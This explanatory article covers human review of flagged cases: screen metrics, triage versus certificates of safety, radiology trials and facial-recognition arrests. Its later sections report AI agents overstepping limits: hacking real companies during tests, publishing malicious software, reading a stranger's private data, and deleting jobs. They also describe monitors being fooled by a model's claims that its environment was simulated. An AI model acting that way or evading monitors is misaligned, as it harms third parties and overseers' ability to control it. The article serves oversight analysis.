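# Human review of cases flagged by automated screening tools

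## What a screen, a flag and a human review are

Human review of flagged cases is a way for a few people to check a large number of cases. An automated tool screens every case and flags some, then a person reviews the flagged cases and decides what to do about them. Hospitals use this method for medical scans, banks for transfers and welfare offices for benefit claims. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists benefit eligibility, diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the decisions that now rely on automation. Some of the tools are AI systems and others follow fixed rules written by people.

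AI developers and the public bodies that test their models use the same arrangement. Their cases are often transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of transcripts in its tests, each dozens of pages long, according to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses AI tools to search transcripts for models that cheated on a test, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

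Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also screens training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. A faulty environment can reward cheating, which may teach the model to cheat. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it froze changes to its environments for about a month that spring and flagged more than 10% of those in use.

### The path of one case

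A *screen* is an automated tool that scores every case and flags those above a threshold that someone has chosen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that analyses each head CT scan in an emergency department, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of bleeding. A scan that scores above the threshold gets a *flag*, which signals that a person should look at the case but is not a finding that the patient is bleeding.

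The scan then joins the *queue*, the flagged cases waiting for review. A radiologist looks at the images and chooses a *disposition*, which means upholding the flag, dismissing it or escalating it to someone better placed to decide. The last step, and the only one the patient notices, is the consequence, which here is whether treatment starts.

This path can fail even when the screen and the reviewer are good. For example, a screen can't flag a case it never receives. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found the break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the search used for that scan had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, scanned it, and found another break-in.

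A flagged case can also fail to reach a reviewer. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous exchanges on platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Flagged traffic reached no reviewer, and nobody could find it afterwards without going back to the raw transcripts.

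When each step works, a flag can lead quickly to human review and action. During one of UK AISI's own tests, staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of an alert. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real public software project, and they ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Sometimes a model, rather than a person, reviews the flagged cases. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Anthropic had Claude review those. That seems like too many for people to have read. A model that checks another tool's flags is a second screen, and human review begins only when a person opens the case.

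### Measuring the screen

Suppose a developer runs a screen over 100,000 AI transcripts, 100 of which are truly bad because the model did something it had no permission to do. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly bad, here 0.1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly bad cases that the screen flags. This screen has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and misses 10. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that the screen leaves unflagged, here 98%. Of the 99,900 harmless transcripts, the screen leaves 97,902 unflagged and wrongly flags 1,998.

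| Assumed numbers | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: 90 out of 2,088, or 4.3%. For every bad transcript in the queue, the reviewers will open about 22 harmless ones. That sounds like a terrible screen, and it isn't one. Harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a 2% error rate among them swamps the 90 real finds. With base rate $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the general formula is

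$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the screen's two error rates. If the same screen is run on a batch in which 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad, precision rises to about 31%. A precision figure that a vendor measured on someone else's cases is therefore a poor guide to what one's own reviewers will find.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The assumed screen sorts 97,992 of the 100,000 transcripts correctly, or 98%, but a tool that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right.

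The last measure, the *elusion rate*, is the share of unflagged cases that are truly bad. Here it is 10 out of 97,912, or about 0.01%. Although the rate is low, those ten are a tenth of all the bad transcripts, and nobody opens them. The term comes from legal document review, where lawyers draw a sample from the "null set", the documents that the software has put aside as irrelevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion sample on its own can overestimate recall, the lawyers' word for sensitivity.

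Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to get, because calculating it requires knowing which transcripts are bad. The invented example specifies the 100 bad transcripts, but in real life nobody has that list, or they wouldn't need a screen. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a small case in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They wanted to find transcripts in which an AI agent had refused to continue a security exercise, so they built a screen that searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases. They then read transcripts by hand and found that models word refusals in many ways, and that some transcripts held clear refusals with no obvious keyword, which they could not have learned by counting the screen's hits.

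### Adding the reviewers

If the reviewers recognise 80% of the 90 bad transcripts they see, they catch 72. The whole process then misses 28 of the 100 bad transcripts, because nobody reviewed 10 of them and the reviewers failed to recognise the other 18.

Improving one stage helps only up to the limit set by the other. Flawless reviewers would raise the total caught to 90, because the screen misses ten bad transcripts, and a flawless screen would raise it to 80. The process can't catch a larger share of bad cases than its weaker stage does, and it usually catches a smaller one, because the screen and the reviewers must both catch a case. Here the share is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

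That multiplication depends on which cases the 80% was measured on. In the example, it is the reviewers' rate on the bad cases that the screen flagged. If it had been measured on all 100 bad transcripts instead, the reviewers would miss 20 and the screen 10. If the screen's ten misses are all among the reviewers' twenty, because both have trouble with the same subtle cases, the process catches 80. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, it catches 70. The ceiling of 80 holds either way, but anyone who multiplies two published rates should first check which cases each rate describes.

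Both kinds of loss occur in practice. Anthropic's automated monitors missed some faulty training environments. They flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and Anthropic says flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have as a result.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and uphold a flag on a harmless case. This may waste an hour of somebody's time if the case is a transcript, or deprive a family of its income if it is a benefit claim.

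### When a review is meaningful

A high catch rate alone does not show that a reviewer read the cases. In the assumed example, a reviewer who upheld every flag without opening a transcript would catch all 90 bad cases, but would also uphold the flags on 1,998 harmless ones. Accuracy alone has the same problem, because a reviewer who dismissed every flag without opening a transcript would be right almost 96% of the time.

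A review is *meaningful* if the reviewer would reach a different conclusion from the screen's when the evidence supports one, and if that conclusion would change the outcome. A review can meet both conditions even when the reviewer agrees with the screen.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person who oversees an AI system is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes these as the means to step in, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it, command of one's own actions (so not exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer needs the last three to reach a sound conclusion, and causal power for that conclusion to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues concede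 that these conditions remain quite vague, because how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" varies with the setting.

The EDPS draws its line somewhat differently. For EDPS, "meaningful" oversight is active involvement that improves the system's decisions, as opposed to a formality, and "effective" oversight has a tangible good effect on outcomes. It is useful to keep the reviewer's position apart from the results. Reviewers with full evidence and full authority may still miss 18 bad cases out of 90; their review is meaningful and could be better. A reviewer who sees only the score and has to click "confirm" is in a different situation, and more training won't fix it. (What courts and regulators require is a separate matter, with its own definitions.)

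Either condition can be met without the other. A reviewer with the authority to dismiss any flag may lack the time to read the transcript, or may have the time but fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated tool's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Another reviewer may see that the screen is wrong but be unable to overrule it. EDPS points out that even people with the formal right to override a system may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves correct.

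### Overseeing cases and overseeing the screen

In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. That power over the tool is different from the power to correct one student's grade.

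Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight deals with the tool and its surroundings, as when a designer notices over many scans that the software's performance is drifting and retrains it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who keeps overriding the same kind of error can also report the pattern to people who can change the software or suspend its use.

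In the transcript example, suppose that several hundred of the 1,998 harmless cases come from a single badly worded test that triggers the screen every time. A reviewer who dismisses them one by one is correct, but the test will keep triggering flags. To prevent this, someone has to notice the pattern and have the authority to change the screen or the test.

Missed cases make the difference clearer, because overseeing individual flags cannot catch them. After its break-ins, Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcripts to see whether it would have flagged them. In the most serious incident, in which a model published malicious software to a public repository, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only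 its actions, their results and the user's messages, the rate rose to about 50%. This was an easier test than finding an unknown failure, because Anthropic already knew where to look. Still, people found the weakness only by examining the monitor itself, since even the most diligent reviewer of its flags would have had almost nothing from that incident to review.

Case reviewers supply part of what the overseers of a screen need. Their decisions, if mostly right, give a running estimate of the screen's precision, but no information about the 97,912 transcripts that nobody opened.

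## Triage and certificates of safety

Anyone who sets up a screen has to decide what it means when a case gets no flag. In the invented example, 97,912 transcripts have none. The developer can treat them as transcripts nobody has read or as having passed a check. The software is the same either way, but treating them as having passed a check requires far more evidence.

*Triage* means using a screen to decide which cases people look at first or most closely. A *certificate of safety* is a claim, with a stated degree of confidence, that a case or a whole set of cases is free of the problem.

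| | Triage | Certificate of safety |
|---|---|---|
| What it claims | Flagged cases are more likely to be bad than the rest | Unflagged cases are free of the problem, to a stated confidence |
| Evidence it needs | Bad cases are more common in the queue than outside it | A measured rate of bad cases among the unflagged, for everything the certificate covers |
| What happens to unflagged cases | They wait for ordinary review, or stay on record as unread | Nobody looks again |
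| Who bears the cost of a miss | Whoever has to wait longer, as long as ordinary review follows | Whoever the bad case harms, in full |

The assumed screen is excellent for triage. One in 23 flagged transcripts is bad, compared with about one in 9,800 unflagged ones. A reviewer is therefore about 420 times as likely to find a bad transcript by opening a flagged one as by opening an unflagged one. The developer can benefit from this without knowing exactly how many bad transcripts the screen misses.

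### Why "99.99% harmless" certifies little

The developer could truthfully report that 99.99% of the unflagged transcripts are harmless, but this figure says little about the screen's performance because 99.9% of all the transcripts were harmless before it ran. If a useless tool flagged 2,088 transcripts at random, about 99.9% of the rest would still be harmless. If a screen missed half of the bad transcripts, the figure would be 99.95%. These percentages are almost the same, although that screen would miss 50 bad transcripts and the assumed screen misses ten.

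With base rate $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the elusion rate is

$$\text{elusion} = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + c\,(1-p)} \approx p \cdot \frac{1-s}{c} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

In the example, $(1-s)/c$ is 0.1/0.98, or about a tenth, so the screen made bad transcripts about ten times rarer in the unflagged pile than in the full set. The rest of the 99.99% came from the low base rate.

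Certifying the whole set as safe is even harder. The unflagged set in the example fails because it contains ten bad transcripts. If a new batch also left 97,912 transcripts unflagged, each with the same small, independent chance of being bad, the chance that all of them were harmless would be about 1 in 22,000.

How much this matters depends on what the bad transcripts contain, but the elusion rate counts them all equally. Ten cases in which an agent edited a file it should have left alone are a nuisance, while one case in which it broke into a stranger's network may be a disaster.

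Another problem with calling the transcript screen triage is that nobody is going to read the 97,912 unflagged transcripts later, whereas a hospital can have somebody read its unflagged scans the same day. In practice, the screen clears those transcripts. Recording them as "unread" at least avoids a false claim and reminds the next person that the ten are still among them.

### How radiology draws the line

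The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the distinction between triage and certifying safety to a category of medical device. Its rule 21 CFR 892.2080 covers software that analyses scans and alerts clinicians to urgent ones, such as the stroke software from the company Viz.ai that the FDA authorised in 2018. Under the rule, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It runs alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient.

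A radiologist therefore still reads the scans that the software did not flag, and can catch a stroke that it missed. A patient whose stroke the software misses should get the same care as they would have without it, though perhaps later, because flagged scans are read first. This assumes that the radiologist reads unflagged scans as carefully as before.

At least one product, ChestLink, is allowed in Europe to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark for this use in 2022. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated what such a tool would do with the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and 616 of the 617 critical ones. This sensitivity required a very cautious threshold,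 so the tool could have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

By those counts, the software would have cleared 130 X-rays, ten of them abnormal, which is an elusion rate of 7.7%. The assumed transcript screen has a sensitivity of only 90% but an elusion rate of 0.01%. The chest software is a much better detector, but its elusion rate is higher because 72% of its patients had an abnormal X-ray. An elusion rate quoted without the base rate makes a screen for something rare look better than it is.

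### What the MASAI trial tested

Sweden's breast screening programme has produced the best trial evidence on sharing this work between software and people. Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, commercially available software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the images, so it helped with detection as well as sorting.

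The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), an interim analysis in 2023 found that the AI arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and another found that it detected 29% more cancers.

Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the screening missed, so the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are found after a clear result and before the next screening round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. epocrates gives a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading, and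 a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

Those rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11, so the word "cuts" in AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial set out to show that the AI arrangement was no worse than double reading on this measure, and it did. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, although some of the extra cancers counted may be slow-growing ones that would never have made the woman ill.

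Every woman in MASAI's AI group had at least one radiologist read her mammogram, so the 80.5% is the sensitivity of the software and the radiologists together, not of the software alone. The trial supports dropping one of two readers for most scans. A hospital that wants to drop both for scans the software scores as low risk would need separate evidence, such as a count of the cancers that the sole reader found among those scans in the trial.

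### What a certificate would need

If the developer in the example still wants to certify its unflagged transcripts, it first has to define which transcripts and which kinds of bad behaviour the certificate covers. Then it needs records showing that the screen ran on every one of those transcripts. It also needs to measure the elusion rate by having people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

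Even then, the certificate covers only the cases the developer measured. Next month's transcripts may come from a new model that misbehaves in ways that did not appear in those cases. Behavior can also change in response to the screen. A fraudster who learns that a bank's screen flags transfers above a certain sum will send smaller ones, and the elusion rate the bank measured earlier will no longer be accurate.

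Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how easily a large organisation with every reason to be careful can fall short on these points.

### The search that missed a batch

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own security tests on 23 July, and it halted all of them the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

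In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left access open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software described earlier, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, and had not known that anyone was supposed to be looking for the attacks that harmed them.

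Anthropic explains that it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search worked very well as triage, finding three real break-ins in about a day, but it could not support the claim that there were only three. The July post dated the earliest incidents to April, but the batch that the search had missed contained an incident from January.

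Anthropic found that batch while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was going to investigate the incidents, not by checking the search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had disabled its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it. It then went out over the open internet, got administrator access to a stranger's system and read one person's private information. It stopped when its computing budget ran out.

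The July search was weak in its scope. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the environments were open, so no reliable list of the open ones existed. Anthropic's second search, the two-stage scan of roughly 481 million transcripts described earlier, did not rely on such a list. It covered training environments, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. It looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

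Rediscovering all four incidents is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A screen that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also similar, since they all came from security tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan. The wider search is still much better evidence than the July one. It supports the strong claim that "we looked almost everywhere for this kind of incident and found four", but that claim is weaker than a certificate of safety.

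Critics have focused on what prompted the search. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observes that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes the same point against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. He overstates the scale, because 141,006 is the number of runs in which Claude could have had access, not the number in which it did. But he is right about the inference, because the absence of alarms before 23 July was no evidence that these tests were safe.

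### Eleven months without flags

The July search looked in too few places. A simpler failure occurred on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifiers, which block exchanges likely to help someone build a biological weapon, did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access in that time and generated some 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026.

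The setting that turned off the screen also stopped the logging, so the platforms recorded no flags for eleven months. An empty log looks the same whether the traffic is clean or the screen is off. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 during this period, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

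Nobody could safely clear the people on these platforms without review. Their employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired, for instance into a red-teaming role, where the job is to provoke dangerous answers.

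Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the affected period. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, specifies that the scan covered retained transcripts. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a harmless or harmful purpose.

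That is real human review, and it is reassuring about the 62, but it leaves more doubt about the red-teaming transcripts. Staff left 348 of the 378 unread, apparently because of their category, which is the one where Anthropic says a malicious contractor could have hidden. If five of the 378 had been bad, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Reading flagged transcripts also doesn't measure what Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

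Anthropic also cites the length of the conversations as evidence that little harm was done. Most were short, and it believes that serious help with a biological weapon takes weeks of sustained contact. Zvi doubts this, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. Neither can settle the question from the flags. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

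### Screens that see only a sample

A screening tool can be running and still check very little of the traffic. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic covers 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding agents and 0.2% of other programmatic traffic in which a model uses tools. All the security incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

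Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how common a problem is, but a poor way to find a particular rare case. If the developer in the invented example ran its screen on only 200 of the 100,000 transcripts (0.2%), there would be an 82% chance that the sample included none of the 100 bad ones. The screen would then catch none of them, despite its 90% sensitivity.

Some of Anthropic's traffic was not monitored. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. The deletion led people to notice the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

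Where the monitors do run, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Zvi reports that this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185. In two of Anthropic's tests, it also discarded most of the true positives. That loss may be acceptable if the aim is to give a small team enough worthwhile records to read each week, but it means the team can't make any claim about the records the filter discarded.

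A good test result would not last either. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the three break-ins it disclosed in July, but before them it had never run a test that, like them, mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its proper scope. Models could also adapt to the monitors, since a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them. It also admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring.

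### The case for clearing cases automatically

Automatic clearance can still be reasonable in some settings, because human readers are often scarce and sometimes worse. Lund University points out that breast radiologists are in short supply. The time they spend on normal scans can keep someone with a lump waiting. Jessie Gommers, the MASAI paper's lead author, says in a statement quoted by AJMC that easing radiologists' workload might shorten waiting times for other patients.

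Human reading doesn't certify that a case is safe either, and people, unlike software, get tired towards the end of a list. In MASAI, two radiologists per scan achieved a sensitivity of 73.8%, so about a quarter of the cancers in that group were found only later. In the Danish chest X-ray study, routine radiologists' reports mentioned an abnormality in 72% of the abnormal cases, compared with 99.1% for the software. Part of that gap may be due to radiologists leaving out findings that were trivial or already known. Their rate was higher for critical cases, at 93.5%, but still lower than the software's.

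The argument from scarcity is even stronger for AI transcripts. In the invented example, a person reading the unflagged transcripts would open about 9,800 for each bad one. No employer will pay for that, and few readers would still be paying attention when they reached the bad one. The fair comparison is between automatic clearance and the review people would actually do, which may be none.

Automated screens, however, can fail on many cases at once. A tired radiologist misses a scan here and there, and a colleague may catch it, but one wrong setting removed the protection from 133 million exchanges, and one incomplete search left out a whole batch of transcripts. A hospital that clears normal X-rays automatically can limit this danger if it confirms every day that the software ran on every scan, has people read a random sample of the cleared scans, and stops automatic clearance when misses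 rise. With those checks, automatic clearance may well be safer than an exhausted reader, and the hospital would have no way of knowing this without them.

### When a flag is taken as proof

The opposite mistake, which police forces have made, is to treat a flag as proof of wrongdoing. In the invented example, only 4.3% of flagged transcripts are bad, so a developer that punished someone for every flag would be wrong about 96% of the time.

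Facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the faces that most resemble it. It usually returns some faces even if the culprit isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is innocent. Its results are only triage, a list of people a detective might look into.

*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Kashmir Hill, *New York Times*, 2020) describes the first publicly known wrongful arrest resulting from a false facial recognition match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photo. A warning in capitals on the report sent to detectives stated that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause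 for an arrest.

The detectives did seek a second opinion, by showing a line-up that included Williams's photo to a security contractor, who picked him out. But she had seen the thief only in the same video. Williams was in the line-up because he looked like the man in that video, so her choice confirmed the resemblance but gave no independent evidence that he had been in the shop.

Three years later Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a facial-recognition match and a photo line-up. *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, *Washington Post*, 2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed such matches. Police could have ruled out most of those people with basic work such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

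Williams sued Detroit, which settled in 2024. Under the settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial-recognition match or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They first need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.

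## How reviewers misjudge flagged and unflagged cases

Reviewers can uphold a flag on a harmless case, dismiss a flag on a bad one, or overlook a problem that the screen did not flag. In the invented example, reviewers miss 18 of the 100 bad transcripts because they wrongly dismiss the flags, and another ten because the screen did not flag them.

Automation bias accounts for only some of these errors. A reviewer who trusts the screen too much will uphold wrong flags, but one who has seen hundreds of false alarms is more likely to dismiss a correct flag. Psychologists therefore divide trust into *compliance*, which is acting on a flag, and *reliance*, which is assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no flag. Someone with an oversensitive smoke alarm may have low compliance and high reliance, waving a towel at it whenever it goes off but still sleeping soundly when it is quiet.

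In theory, reviewers' compliance with flags should depend on the screen's precision, and their reliance on the absence of a flag should depend on its elusion rate. With the assumed screen, they should therefore view flags with some suspicion but have a lot of trust that any one unflagged transcript was correctly passed over. In practice, people don't fully separate compliance from reliance.

### How false alarms and misses affect trust

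In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half the trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group worked unaided. The others heard a spoken alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

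Both faulty alerts were right in 60% of the 80 trials that counted. One sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

Students with the miss-prone alert still trusted it when it sounded. They responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds). But they no longer trusted its silence, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. They steered worse because they kept checking the gauge.

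Students with the alert prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, and they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Their steering also suffered while the alert was silent, although this alert never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. They ended up worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students who had no alert at all. So false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. (Misses have slightly lowered compliance in other work.)

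Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms damage their trust in the alert as a whole. The number of alerts may also have mattered, since one group heard 72 and the other heard eight. With about eight students per group, the experiment was too small to separate these explanations.

Transcript reviewers are in a worse position than the students for two reasons. The students' alert was right more than half the times it sounded, whereas the assumed screen is right about once in 23 flags. The students' display also flashed green or red after each trial, so they learned about every mistake. A transcript reviewer discovers false alarms by opening the flagged transcripts, but nothing reveals the ten bad transcripts that the screen missed. The reviewer will therefore learn from experience to distrust flags, but not to doubt that unflagged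 transcripts are fine.

### Upholding a wrong flag

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

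| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, still correctly judged fewer than half of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions. When the wrong suggestion was too high, the equivalent of a false flag, the inexperienced radiologists followed it much more than the very experienced ones.

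The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. A hospital whose software is usually right would therefore have trouble telling from everyday accuracy which radiologists were reading the scan and which were copying the suggestion.

The table compares different mammograms, so some of the drop may have come from the 12 being harder to rate. BI-RADS also has several steps, and a rating that is one step off doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%.

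Some of these misjudgments may come from ordinary deference to advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians who got inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who got accurate advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague made no difference. If reviewers defer in the same way, replacing the screening tool with a person who passes on a verdict wouldn't help much.

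More recent evidence is mixed. When a team in Milan gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI recommendations, the radiologists followed them in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. But *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong prompts could coincide with better decisions. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with commercial AI software. In the 14 cases where the software had marked something suspicious in a woman without cancer, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it.

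Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that radiologists handle false prompts well. That is generous, because at a specificity of 39% the typical reader would still have called back about six in ten of these healthy women. The improvement may have come from the suspicion scores shown with the prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have sent for more tests when unaided. After the software marked three spots on it, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, only two would have. A low score can reassure a reader who was already worried, but Dratsch's radiologists were given a category, which seems more definite than a score.

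### Overlooking what the screen did not flag

In the same British experiment, the software did far more harm by failing to flag cancers than by giving false prompts. The test set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, so a typical reader went from finding ten of the 14 to finding five or six. Everyone did the unaided round first, and something else may have changed in the six weeks between rounds, but probably not enough to make experienced readers miss four or five more cancers.

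The effect is much older than today's AI. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Twenty readers saw 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the software missed 20 of them. The readers did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, so they had 19 other readers read the same cases without any marks.

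| Cancers, by what the software did | Readers who saw the marks | Readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% found | 90% found |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% found | 66% found |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% found | 46% found |

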